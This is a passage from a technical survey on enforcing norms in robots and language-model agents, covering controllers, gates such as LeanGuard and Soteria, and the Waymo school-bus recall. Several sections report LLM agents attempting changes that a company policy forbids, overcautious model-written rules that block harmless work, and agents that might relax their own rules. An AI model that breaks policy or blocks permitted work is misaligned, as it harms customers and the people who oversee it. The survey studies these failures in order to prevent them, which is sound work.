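| Permission to share her records, and a ban on upsetting her husband | No | The agent may share them only if this does not upset him |

If the ban covers everything that the permission covers, the later instruction wins. Otherwise the ban wins wherever the two overlap, regardless of order. Olson and colleagues prove that the agent never concludes that an act is both permitted and forbidden in the same situation.

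The agent uses these conclusions as a precondition of its plans. Before the agent answers a question about Karli, its planner checks whether she currently permits the answer. If she doesn't, the agent replies that it can't say. A new instruction therefore takes effect at the next question, without anyone editing a plan.

Olson and colleagues built this into SocialBot, a dialogue agent, and tested it on 1,536 short artificial dialogues. In each one, a user states two preferences and two privacy rules, and another user then asks about the preferences. SocialBot gave the expected answer every time. The test covered every type of conflict but only one action, sharing a preference. The researchers wrote the expected answers, so the result does not show that users would agree with those answers.

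In one dialogue, Plato forbids SocialBot to tell Socrates what drinks he likes, and then says that it may share what he thinks of juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and SocialBot refuses to answer. Plato may have intended this, or he may have wanted to lift the ban for juice. Refusing is the cautious choice when a secret is at stake, but it can do harm. Suppose a user tells a care robot never to share anything with her son, and later allows it to tell people if she falls. By the same logic, the robot must not tell her son about a fall, even if he is the only other person in the house. If it had time, the robot could have asked her what she meant when she gave the second instruction.

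The method depends on background knowledge. If the agent doesn't know that prescriptions are part of a medical record, a later ban on sharing records will not cancel an earlier permission to discuss prescriptions. The method also follows only one person's norms at a time and reduces duties to permissions. When Karli says that the agent *must* tell her children about her health, the agent is permitted to tell them but is never made to do so. A permission is therefore not enough for ALMI's duty to call for help.

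Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to adapt to norms that become known only after deployment while preserving the guarantees established during development. They cite *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (2025), by Partis, Calinescu and colleagues, as a step towards agents that adapt to such norms while running. If a system synthesises new behaviour at runtime, its SLEEC rules must constrain that synthesis too. The agent must also detect that a norm has changed, which is again a grounding problem.

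### Recomputing only part of a controller

A synthesised controller offers the strongest guarantee and usually needs the most work after a change, but engineers can sometimes reuse part of the old computation. In a safety game, making a rule stricter can turn safe states into losing ones but never the reverse, so the algorithm can start from the losing states it has already found. When the care home bans its robot from reversing, for example, the algorithm keeps the two losing states of the doorway game and only has to add a third. Relaxing a rule leaves safe states safe, so the algorithm has to re-examine only the losing ones.

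A maximally permissive strategy, which lists every safe move in each state, can make even this unnecessary. The engineer deletes the moves that the new rule forbids. If every safe state still has at least one move, the strategy is still safe, because the remaining moves lead only to safe states. A ban on waiting in the doorway meets this condition, but the ban on reversing leaves the robot no safe move in that third state. A controller that stores a single move for each state must be recomputed whenever a rule forbids one of those moves.

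These shortcuts apply to bans on moves or states that the model already contains. A new deadline requires adding a counter to the model. A new ban can leave a controller safe but unable to reach its goal, so the engineer has to check goals separately.

Engineers can also prepare for rule changes they foresee. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, propose systems whose norms change with circumstances and study how hard it is to compute and recognise such norms. A care home could use this approach to apply separate day and night rules by including the time of day in the model. The controller then needs no update at nightfall, but the model grows with every change engineers prepare for.

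Replacing a controller while the robot is moving is also difficult, because the new controller's proof applies only if it starts in a safe state. Suppose the ban on reversing takes effect when the robot is in the first doorway cell and the patient is near. No controller can then guarantee compliance. If the switch is delayed by one turn, the old controller takes the robot back to its room, where the new one can safely take over.

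In their work on run-time enforcement, De Sanctis and colleagues require a system to be in a *quiescent* state, meaning stable enough for the change to be safe, before its behaviour changes. This isn't sufficient when the rules change, because a robot standing still in a doorway can be unable to comply with the new rule.

### What each method has to redo

The table compares how the methods handle a new rule that is stricter than the old ones. The times come from the experiments described so far and measure either a computation from scratch or a single decision. They don't include the time people need to write and check the rule.

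| Method | What has to be redone | Measured time | What lapses in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised controller | The formula, often the model, and the game | 3.9 seconds to 46 minutes for a library of strategies on small game graphs | The proof covers only the old rules |
| Planner | The rule and its rank; the next plan then uses them | About 0.1 seconds per plan for a simulated car, 12.5 seconds per push for the robot arm | Plans already under way may break the new rule; there was never a proof beyond the planning horizon |
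| Trained policy | The penalties, sometimes the features, then training and testing | 5 minutes to an hour for one rule in *Breakout* | The policy ignores the new rule, and earlier tests do not cover it |
| Shield | The safety game; the policy can stay | Up to 2 seconds for small models | The old shield lets through actions that break the new rule |
| Enforcer that evaluates rules directly | The rule file | 76 milliseconds from a change in conditions to a command | Very little, but there was never a proof that a lawful action would exist |

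The robot arm spent almost all its 12.5 seconds searching for a plan, while a legal verdict took only 16.6 milliseconds. A planner therefore adopts a new law quickly, because it was going to plan again anyway, but it must repeat the slow search at every step, even when the law has not changed. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* makes the same criticism of agents that ensure compliance by continual replanning. A synthesised controller, by contrast, takes a long time to compute but only looks up its next move at run time.

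Engineers can combine the two approaches by having an enforcer apply the new rule at once while a computer elsewhere synthesises a new controller. The new controller takes over when the robot reaches a state that is safe under the new rules. Until then, for a few minutes or hours, the system has a weaker guarantee. If that is too risky, the robot has to stop, provided that stopping breaks no duty. Calinescu and colleagues already separate the guardrails from the rest of the agent, so that engineers can update them after a change in consent or emergency procedures without retraining the whole agent.

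Direct enforcement also needs software that preserves the meaning of the rules after each update. *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming* presents CO-SLEEC, which turns SLEEC rules into pieces of program that the robot switches on and off as its situation changes. CO-SLEEC is meant to preserve that meaning while the robot adapts.

### Who may change the rules

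When norms are explicit, one edit affects every agent that uses them. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes an approach where human designers revise the norms and then switch the system over to them at a suitable point, for example by shutting it down and restarting it. For De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation robot, experts write and refine the rules, while a separate administrator configures the system and inspects its logs.

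Patients still have some control, because several rules include their choices as conditions. The robot encourages a tired patient unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence, and it withholds medical data if the patient has not consented to sharing it. When a patient changes their mind, only the facts to which the rules apply change. The rules already cover both choices, so any check of the rule set remains valid. This is the safest way to give users control, but it works only for choices that the experts foresaw.

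Olson and colleagues let users write new rules, but only about their own information. That boundary is harder to draw in a shared home. If ALMI's user says "never phone anyone", the ban protects their privacy but also stops the robot from reporting a fire that threatens the neighbours. A user should need someone else's approval to waive a rule, unless the rule exists only for that user's benefit.

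Any new rule also needs to be checked against the existing ones. Adding one rule to the dressing robot's 21 creates at most 21 new pairs to compare, and the original 210 don't need to be checked again. The earlier pairwise checks averaged about 47 seconds each, so checking a rule that shares events with five others would take roughly four minutes. That is fast enough for an overnight change but too slow for a conversation, so a robot might accept a spoken rule provisionally and tell the user later if it conflicts with another.

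*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* also describes agents that help create and revise norms by reasoning about the values behind them. An agent that can relax its own rules can avoid them even more easily than one that starts a conversation just before mealtime. Slavkovik and colleagues propose recording some violations as calls for reform, which is safer because the agent supplies evidence that a rule works badly and people decide whether to change it.

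Restricting who can edit the rule file does not fully protect a system that also takes its rules from its surroundings. The robot arm reads the colour of the sign from a camera image, so holding a green card in front of the camera might make it treat the centre as open. Engineers can require a digital signature for an uploaded rule, but a self-driving car has to obey temporary road signs, which have no such signature.

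## Applying the methods to agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, receives instructions and replies in text. It acts through *tool calls*, structured requests to other software, such as "cancel reservation RES123". An airline that uses such an agent for customer service typically writes its policy into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. If the booking software accepts any well-formed request, it will also process cancellations that the policy forbids.

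Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied such failures in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, 78 per cent of the failures left wrong data in the booking system without an error message.

Synthesis and shielding need a model of what can happen next. An engineer can list the states of a doorway, but not everything a customer might write or the agent might answer. Tool calls are easier to control because each has a name and arguments that a program can check against the company's records. Some engineers therefore put an enforcer between the agent and its tools. Others train the language model to reason from written rules.

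### Norms that depend on meaning

Many norms for these agents concern consent, confidentiality or authority, and code cannot determine whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent to a charge. This is the same grounding problem that arises with camera images, but here the input is sentences. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues say in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* that legal policies are hard to compute with, partly because they are written in natural language and partly because they refer to information that is hard to define for a computer.

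Engineers can avoid some judgements about meaning by having the code check a recorded event instead. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that has the customer confirm a change on a separate trusted screen. The confirmation covers exactly that change and works once, so the code only has to look it up. The code can check authority in a similar way, for example by looking up whether the order belongs to the customer who logged in. Of 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. However, the click is only a proxy for consent, because some customers click without reading.

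Confidentiality is harder to handle this way, because a reply can reveal an illness without naming it, for instance by mentioning an appointment with an oncologist. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) state in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that their monitor cannot check rules about the meaning of free text. Another language model can label each message before a monitor checks it. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which turns messages into atomic propositions and checks the sequence against rules written in temporal logic. The logical check is exact, but a wrong label produces a wrong verdict, just as a wrong cube position did for the robot arm.

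### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules around an agent. Each rule has three main parts:

| Part | Meaning | Bank agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| trigger | The event that activates the rule | The agent is about to transfer money | The robot is about to pour a liquid |
| check | Conditions that must all hold | The recipient is not a family member | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
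| enforce | The intervention | Ask the user to confirm | Stop |

A trigger can be a planned action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The software intercepts the agent at these points, checks the conditions and, if they all hold, intervenes before the action takes effect. It can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model re-examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, so it does not guarantee compliance.

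The language is simpler than the one for SLEEC rules. It has no deadlines, and engineers have to write an exception as an extra condition. The difficult part is the checks, which are ordinary functions in a programming language. For example, a function determines who counts as a "family member". If the user asks the agent to send Bob 100 dollars and knows two people called Bob, the rule helps only if the function identifies the one who would receive the money.

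Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- **Code:** They gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. In 58 of these cases the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 per cent. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they let 58 of them run because they judged them harmless.
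- **Household robot:** Without rules, the simulated robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.
- **Driving:** The rules prevented every violation in eight scenarios where the simulated car had previously broken a traffic law or got stuck.

Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the tests support those rules more than they support the language itself.

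Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did worse. They prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96 per cent of the actions they blocked were hazardous, but they blocked only 71 per cent of the hazardous actions. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Another made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

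### How often enforcers block lawful actions

An enforcer that blocks everything prevents every forbidden call, so its false blocks matter as much as the violations it stops. Reddy and colleagues wrote *gates* for the airline agent, short programs that read the booking database and allow or reject a proposed change. A gate takes the booking date from the database, for example, and ignores what the customer says it is. They counted a block as false if the benchmark's reference solution makes the same change:

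| The gate blocks | Blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a reservation that is not eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 20 |
| Mispricing or wrongly removing bags | 42 | 40 |
| Breaking a rule on basic-economy tickets | 18 | 3 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

All five gates are deterministic and came from the same policy, but the baggage gate was wrong 95 per cent of the time, so engineers need to audit each gate separately.

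With four of the gates (all except the basic-economy one), GPT-4o mini completed 42.0 per cent of the tasks, up from 29.6 per cent. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Blocking a forbidden change can improve success because the change would leave the database in the wrong state, and sometimes the right outcome is to refuse. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a gate blocks the cancellation of an uninsured basic-economy ticket, and the agent explains the policy and keeps to it when the customer demands a supervisor's override.

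The benefit of gates depends on the software behind the tools. Gates did not help on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also reports no significant effect from its own gates on τ²-bench. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent on the airline tasks, but Reddy and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because they did not replicate it.

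False blocks also occur when the enforcer lacks the facts that would make an action lawful. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs and checked rules such as "no payment without earlier approval". The rules fired on 29.3 per cent of all harmless runs and 79.2 per cent of harmless banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. They consider rules with this error rate suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. *POLAR* (2026) notes that some of the calls its enforcer blocked may have been legitimate requests, and that its log of blocked calls cannot show how many.

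### Compiling a company's policy into gates

Every rule in the policy needs a gate, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates writing them. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy text. A program without a language model then checks that each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot. In the airline part of τ²-bench, 37 per cent of the candidates had such defects. One clause, "authenticate the user before any action", became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so the agent could never have used any tool.

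Some rules pass this check but still refuse calls they should allow. Yu and colleagues therefore replay the compiled rules over successful runs recorded without any gate, and flag a rule if it would have refused nearly all the calls to a tool. During development, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to one tool.

With the finished gates, forbidden changes fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of all changes in the airline part, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in retail. The agent used an open model with 26 billion parameters. As with the cube in the centre cell, the measured compliance in the airline part depends on how the engineers read a single clause about confirmation. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the rate without gates is 36.8 per cent instead of 66.3.

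### Proofs about the gate and the plan

LeanGuard adds a proof that the gate applies its rules correctly. Engineers write the policy in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A policy has three kinds of rule, and LeanGuard admits a call only if

1. some *permit* covers it,
2. it meets every applicable *requirement*,
3. no *forbid* applies, and
4. every check runs without an error.

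LeanGuard blocks the call if a record is missing. Reddy and colleagues instead let the call through if the gate crashes. This avoids false blocks caused by software faults, but LeanGuard's approach is safer when the call might do serious harm.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the gate's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy for every history. The agent therefore cannot make a forbidden change, as long as the gate's information is accurate and every consequential call passes through it. On τ²-bench, five models executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without a gate, and none when they ran with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the agent received only notice that its call had failed, and to 70.9 per cent when it also received the rule that the call broke and a hint.

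The proof covers only the rules that someone formalised. When a language model judged the runs against the full written policy, it found violations in 5.6 per cent of runs with the gate and 9.7 per cent without it, though some of these may be the judge's errors. Denying everything without a permit also makes agents less useful if the permits are too narrow. On another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read data but not change it, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

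A gate checks one call at a time, so it can leave the agent with no lawful way to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have the language model write a plan first and verify it before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph whose branches depend on what the tools return. One airline rule says that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it:

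$$\forall c \in \mathit{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \mathit{NoFlown}:\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \mathit{res}(c') = \mathit{res}(c) \;\wedge\; \mathit{result}(c') = \mathit{true}.$$

Every cancellation needs an earlier check on the same reservation that returned "true". Suppose the plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects this plan because no branch contains the check, and it reports the broken rule to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed. The verifier can also require later actions, such as reading a file back after writing to it. A gate that only blocks calls cannot enforce such requirements.

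This differs from synthesising a controller, because failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The model may also depart from a verified plan. With verified plans but no check on each call, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini still broke a rule in 20 per cent of the airline tasks. Soteria therefore also checks each call, and when it blocks a call, it shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan.

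The next table gives the results for 50 airline tasks. "Compliant" is the percentage of tasks without a violation, and "success" the percentage that the agent also completed:

| Model | Policy in the instructions only: compliant / success | AgentSpec: compliant / success | Soteria: compliant / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64 / 34 | 84 / 50 | 100 / 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 / 28 | 76 / 36 | 100 / 62 |
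| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 / 30 | 62 / 26 | 100 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 / 52 | 86 / 56 | 100 / 88 |

The compliance figure for Soteria is less impressive than it looks, because the same 24 formulas both control the agent and define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected and added formulas while they audited the results. *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit on its own score of 20 out of 20, since its designers developed the scenarios together with the rules. The gain in completed tasks is stronger evidence, because the benchmark measures completion independently. However, enforcement raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 cents to 80.

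### Training the model to reason from written rules

Enforcers leave rules about meaning largely uncovered, and a language model can at least interpret such rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason from a written safety policy before they answer:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
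2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They train the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy supplies the reward.

The method resembles norm-guided reinforcement learning, but a language model replaces the theorem prover as the judge. The judge can assess whether a reply reveals a secret, which no prover can do from the text alone, but it can be wrong. OpenAI reported that the trained models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. If the policy changes, the developer must retrain the model or state the change in its instructions.

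Developers also publish the rules they train their models on. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so the company's own rules override those of the business that deploys the model, which override the user's. Like the superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic, this ranking determines which rule prevails in a conflict, but the model applies it by judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

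The first column of results in the table above shows how well trained models follow a company's rules unaided. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four, broke at least one rule in 18 per cent of the airline tasks. In these tests, He and colleagues used a low reasoning setting for the models that had one, so more deliberation might improve the figures. Larger models don't always comply better. In Sankar and colleagues' tests without a gate, the judge found violations in 5.1 per cent of runs by a model with 9 billion parameters and in 6.6 per cent of runs by one with 27 billion.

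GPT-5.2 did not always follow the airline's policy unaided either. Reddy and colleagues report that their four gates blocked at least one change in 43 of its 250 runs, which they take as evidence that it still attempts forbidden changes. Some of these blocks may have stopped permitted changes, since the baggage gate was one of the four.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want agents to obey the law itself, not just company policies, which are short and can be clarified by the people who wrote them. They argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, designers should make agents comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In their view, an agent should serve its principal, the person or body it acts for, but refuse illegal instructions, unlike "AI henchmen",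 which would carry out any order.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in part that officials who refuse unlawful orders limit what a government can do, because it needs people to carry out its orders. If the government replaces these officials with agents that never refuse, this limit disappears. The researchers also propose that the law place duties on the agents themselves, which they think it can do without granting the agents rights.

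One objection is that much of the law is too vague to follow rigorously. Prakken's doubts about traffic law also apply to terms such as "reasonable care". A trained model can classify an act as reasonable, but nobody can prove that a court would agree. If designers make the agent refuse whenever the classification is uncertain, it will also refuse much lawful work.

Another objection is that some laws are unjust, and an agent that always obeys them would enforce them more thoroughly than human officials do. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by focusing on core constitutional and criminal law, but an oppressive government can rewrite those laws too. The proposal protects people best where courts can still strike down unjust laws.

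Strict obedience can also be wrong when the law is just, as Slavkovik and colleagues argue with the example of a taxi that speeds in a medical emergency. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the law often makes exceptions for emergencies, so an agent that uses them is still following the law. The agent then has to establish that the emergency is real, often only from what a user has typed.

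## Judging whether the finished system complies

A regulator, an insurer or a care home that wants to buy a robot has to judge a system that other people built. The developers may report that it complies, but that claim has several parts, and each can fail while the others hold. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of each part:

| Evidence | What it should contain | The risk without it |
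|---|---|---|
| The rules and their sources | Each rule, the statute, guideline or panel decision behind it, and the results of the checks for conflicts and gaps | Nobody can tell whether the developers forgot a norm or rejected it |
| Readings of vague terms | A measurable definition of each term, and who chose it | The same behaviour passes under one reading and fails under another |
| The model's assumptions | What the model takes for granted about people, traffic and hardware, and the grounds for it | A proof may not apply to the place where the system works |
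| The proof or test record | The rules checked, the rules left out, the software version, and every failure with its remedy | Success on a few rules looks like success on all of them |
| Logs | For each decision, the rule applied and the facts used, plus an independent record of those facts | A perception error looks like compliance |

The file should also show which signal in the software stands for each term in the rules. Calinescu and colleagues count this mapping among unsolved engineering problems, partly because norms and machines work on different timescales. A user's consent may last for days, while a robot's control software makes decisions several times a second, so someone has to decide how often the robot checks that the consent still holds.

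### Verifying a design against SLEEC rules

If the developers have a precise model of the robot's control software, a program can check it against the SLEEC rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Engineers draw the software in RoboChart, a graphical language of state machines with clocks and deadlines.
2. A tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP, the notation that also gives the rules their formal meaning.
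3. For each rule, the model checker FDR compares what the design can do with what the rule allows.
4. If the design can do something that the rule does not allow, FDR returns the trace as a counterexample.

The comparison ignores everything that the rule does not mention. Let $t{\restriction}r$ be the trace $t$ with every event deleted except the ticks of the clock and the events named in rule $r$. A design $D$ *conforms* to $r$ if

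$$\text{for every trace } t \text{ of } D \text{ there is a trace } t' \text{ of } r \text{ with } t{\restriction}r = t'{\restriction}r,$$

and if the measures that $r$ uses have the same values at the same points in both traces. The robot may therefore do any amount of other work, as long as the events that matter to the rule come in the right order and on time.

Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to a candidate design for ALMI, the home-care robot, in which the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. Rule R3 requires a call within four minutes of a fall if the user assents. FDR's counterexample runs as follows, with one tick per minute:

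| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | It is mealtime, the user is not occupied, and the robot tells the user about the meal |
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents to a call, and the robot calls emergency support |

With the irrelevant events deleted, the trace contains a fall, five ticks and a call, but R3 allows at most four ticks. The robot abandoned its task before the deadline, but then needed two more minutes to place the call. If the engineers cannot shorten those two minutes, the robot has to drop the ingredients within two minutes of the fall. The repaired rule R3′ keeps the four-minute deadline for users who assent, so this design would fail it too.

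Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked designs for their firefighting drone and dressing robot:

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The checks left out the other rules because these mention capabilities that the modelled designs lack. That is reasonable in a research study whose experts were free to imagine future features, but a buyer told that a drone "passed verification" should ask how many rules the check covered. The checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot.

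When a check fails, either the design or the rule may be wrong. The dressing robot's engineers had added a requirement that a call to the support team must go through within one minute of a fall. Another rule gives a user who abandons dressing two minutes to agree to a second attempt before the robot calls support. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, but dressing is then abandoned, so the second rule blocks the call for two minutes. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the team relaxed it. An assessor could well have asked the team to keep the deadline and change the two-minute rule instead, because an offer to retry dressing is a poor reason to delay help for someone who has fallen.

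The proof covers the RoboChart model. Tools can generate the robot's code from that model, which keeps the two consistent. But the model includes a fall only as an event, without representing how the robot detects it, so an assessor needs separate evidence that the fall detector works.

### Testing by searching for violations

A self-driving car's software is usually too large for this kind of proof, so testers run it in a simulator and look for scenes in which it breaks the law. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) automated this search in *LawBreaker*. They wrote each law from the driver's point of view, with terms such as "traffic light ahead", so that the same formula works on every map.

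Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations lets vehicles that have crossed the stop line continue when the light turns yellow. Sun and colleagues translate this, in simplified form, as

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\mathit{yellow} \wedge \mathit{atStopLine} \Rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathit{speed} > 0.5\big),$$

which means that a car at the line must be moving within two time steps. A second formula requires a car that is still a safe distance from the line to stop within three. The article gives neither number. The program then searches for violations:

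1. It lists the different ways to break each formula. "Always, if $a$ or $b$, then $c$" has two, $a$ without $c$ and $b$ without $c$.
2. It creates random scenes by varying the weather, the time of day, and the positions and speeds of other road users.
3. It runs the driving software in each scene and measures how close the drive came to each violation. Under a limit of 80 km/h, a top speed of 85 scores 5 and a top speed of 70 scores −10.
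4. It keeps the scenes with the highest scores, alters and combines them, and runs the new ones.

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They found 60 relevant rules in the regulations and expressed 57 of them as formulas. They could test only 24, including none of the 12 rules for highways, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. Apollo broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the test drives that broke a law also ended in an accident. In one scene the car hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. In another it misjudged its distance from a turning bus and hit it while overtaking. The newer version had more accidents, 96 against 77, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its use of deep learning for driving decisions.

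Some of the violations come from the translation of the law into formulas. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires them to move, so a car that waits at a green light counts as breaking the law. The same confusion of permission with future action undermined Governatori's translation of the privacy act. Sun and colleagues list such cases separately, as inefficient driving, and an assessor should keep them apart from cars that run red lights.

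The tests also left out perception. Apollo received the true positions of everything around it, as Baidu recommended at the time, so the failures came from its decisions. In a real car, camera errors would add to these failures.

A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of compliance. The formulas could be broken in 82 ways, and the program found between 16 and 25 of them in an average run, depending on the scene and the software version. Tests with purely random scenes found between 15 and 24. ABLE, a later tool (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found violations of 17 per cent more laws than the previous best method on Apollo 6.0 and 25 per cent more on Apollo 7.0. Many of the additional violations were hard to provoke, so a clean result from the older tool would not have ruled them out.

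### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its investigation has since led to a recall and a second inquiry:

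| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall report for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant's mistake |
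| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Its cars were already designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August software release, a car waiting for a bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus and drove on. The fix gives priority to staying stopped while the bus's lights flash or its stop arm is out.

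In defeasible deontic logic, the fix adds a superiority relation between two rules. A pairwise check could have found the conflict in advance if engineers had written both rules explicitly. Tests of the earlier software would probably have missed it, because the conflict did no harm until a different component began to report that the car was obstructing the bus. After an update, developers therefore have to retest every rule that depends on a changed component, including rules they have not edited.

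The Austin incident appears to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

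Here the car applied the right rule to a wrong fact. A log containing only the rule and the assistant's answer would show a lawful decision, and the error was discovered because the bus had its own cameras. Better legal knowledge would not have helped. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes an experimental planner that looks up the law when it meets a school bus with flashing lights and has a language model advise it to stop. Given the answer "No", such a planner would have looked up the wrong law. Having a second assistant confirm that the signals are off before the car drives on would be safer.

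Waymo and the school districts counted different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passes by 20 November. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of them came in November, after software updates meant to solve the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the district's count at 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the release cannot explain them all.

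Waymo had validated its fix before installing it. The Austin district also lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but a district official said that two or three more violations followed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA now says most of the incidents occurred after November 2025. The agency has yet to establish why.

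Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. To judge whether the cars comply, an assessor would need to know how many school buses they met each month and see video of how the cars behaved.

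### What the law counts as compliance

A car can satisfy every formula its manufacturer derived from a statute and still break the law, if a court reads a term such as "safe distance" more strictly than the engineers did. Even so, the formulas and the reasons for them can help the manufacturer show that it took reasonable care, and they give the court a specific interpretation to accept or reject.

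Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to how engineers measure compliance. A self-driving vehicle can be authorised only if it is able to travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Under this test a proof of compliance is useful evidence, but the manufacturer also has to show how often the proof's assumptions fail on real roads. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for it. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

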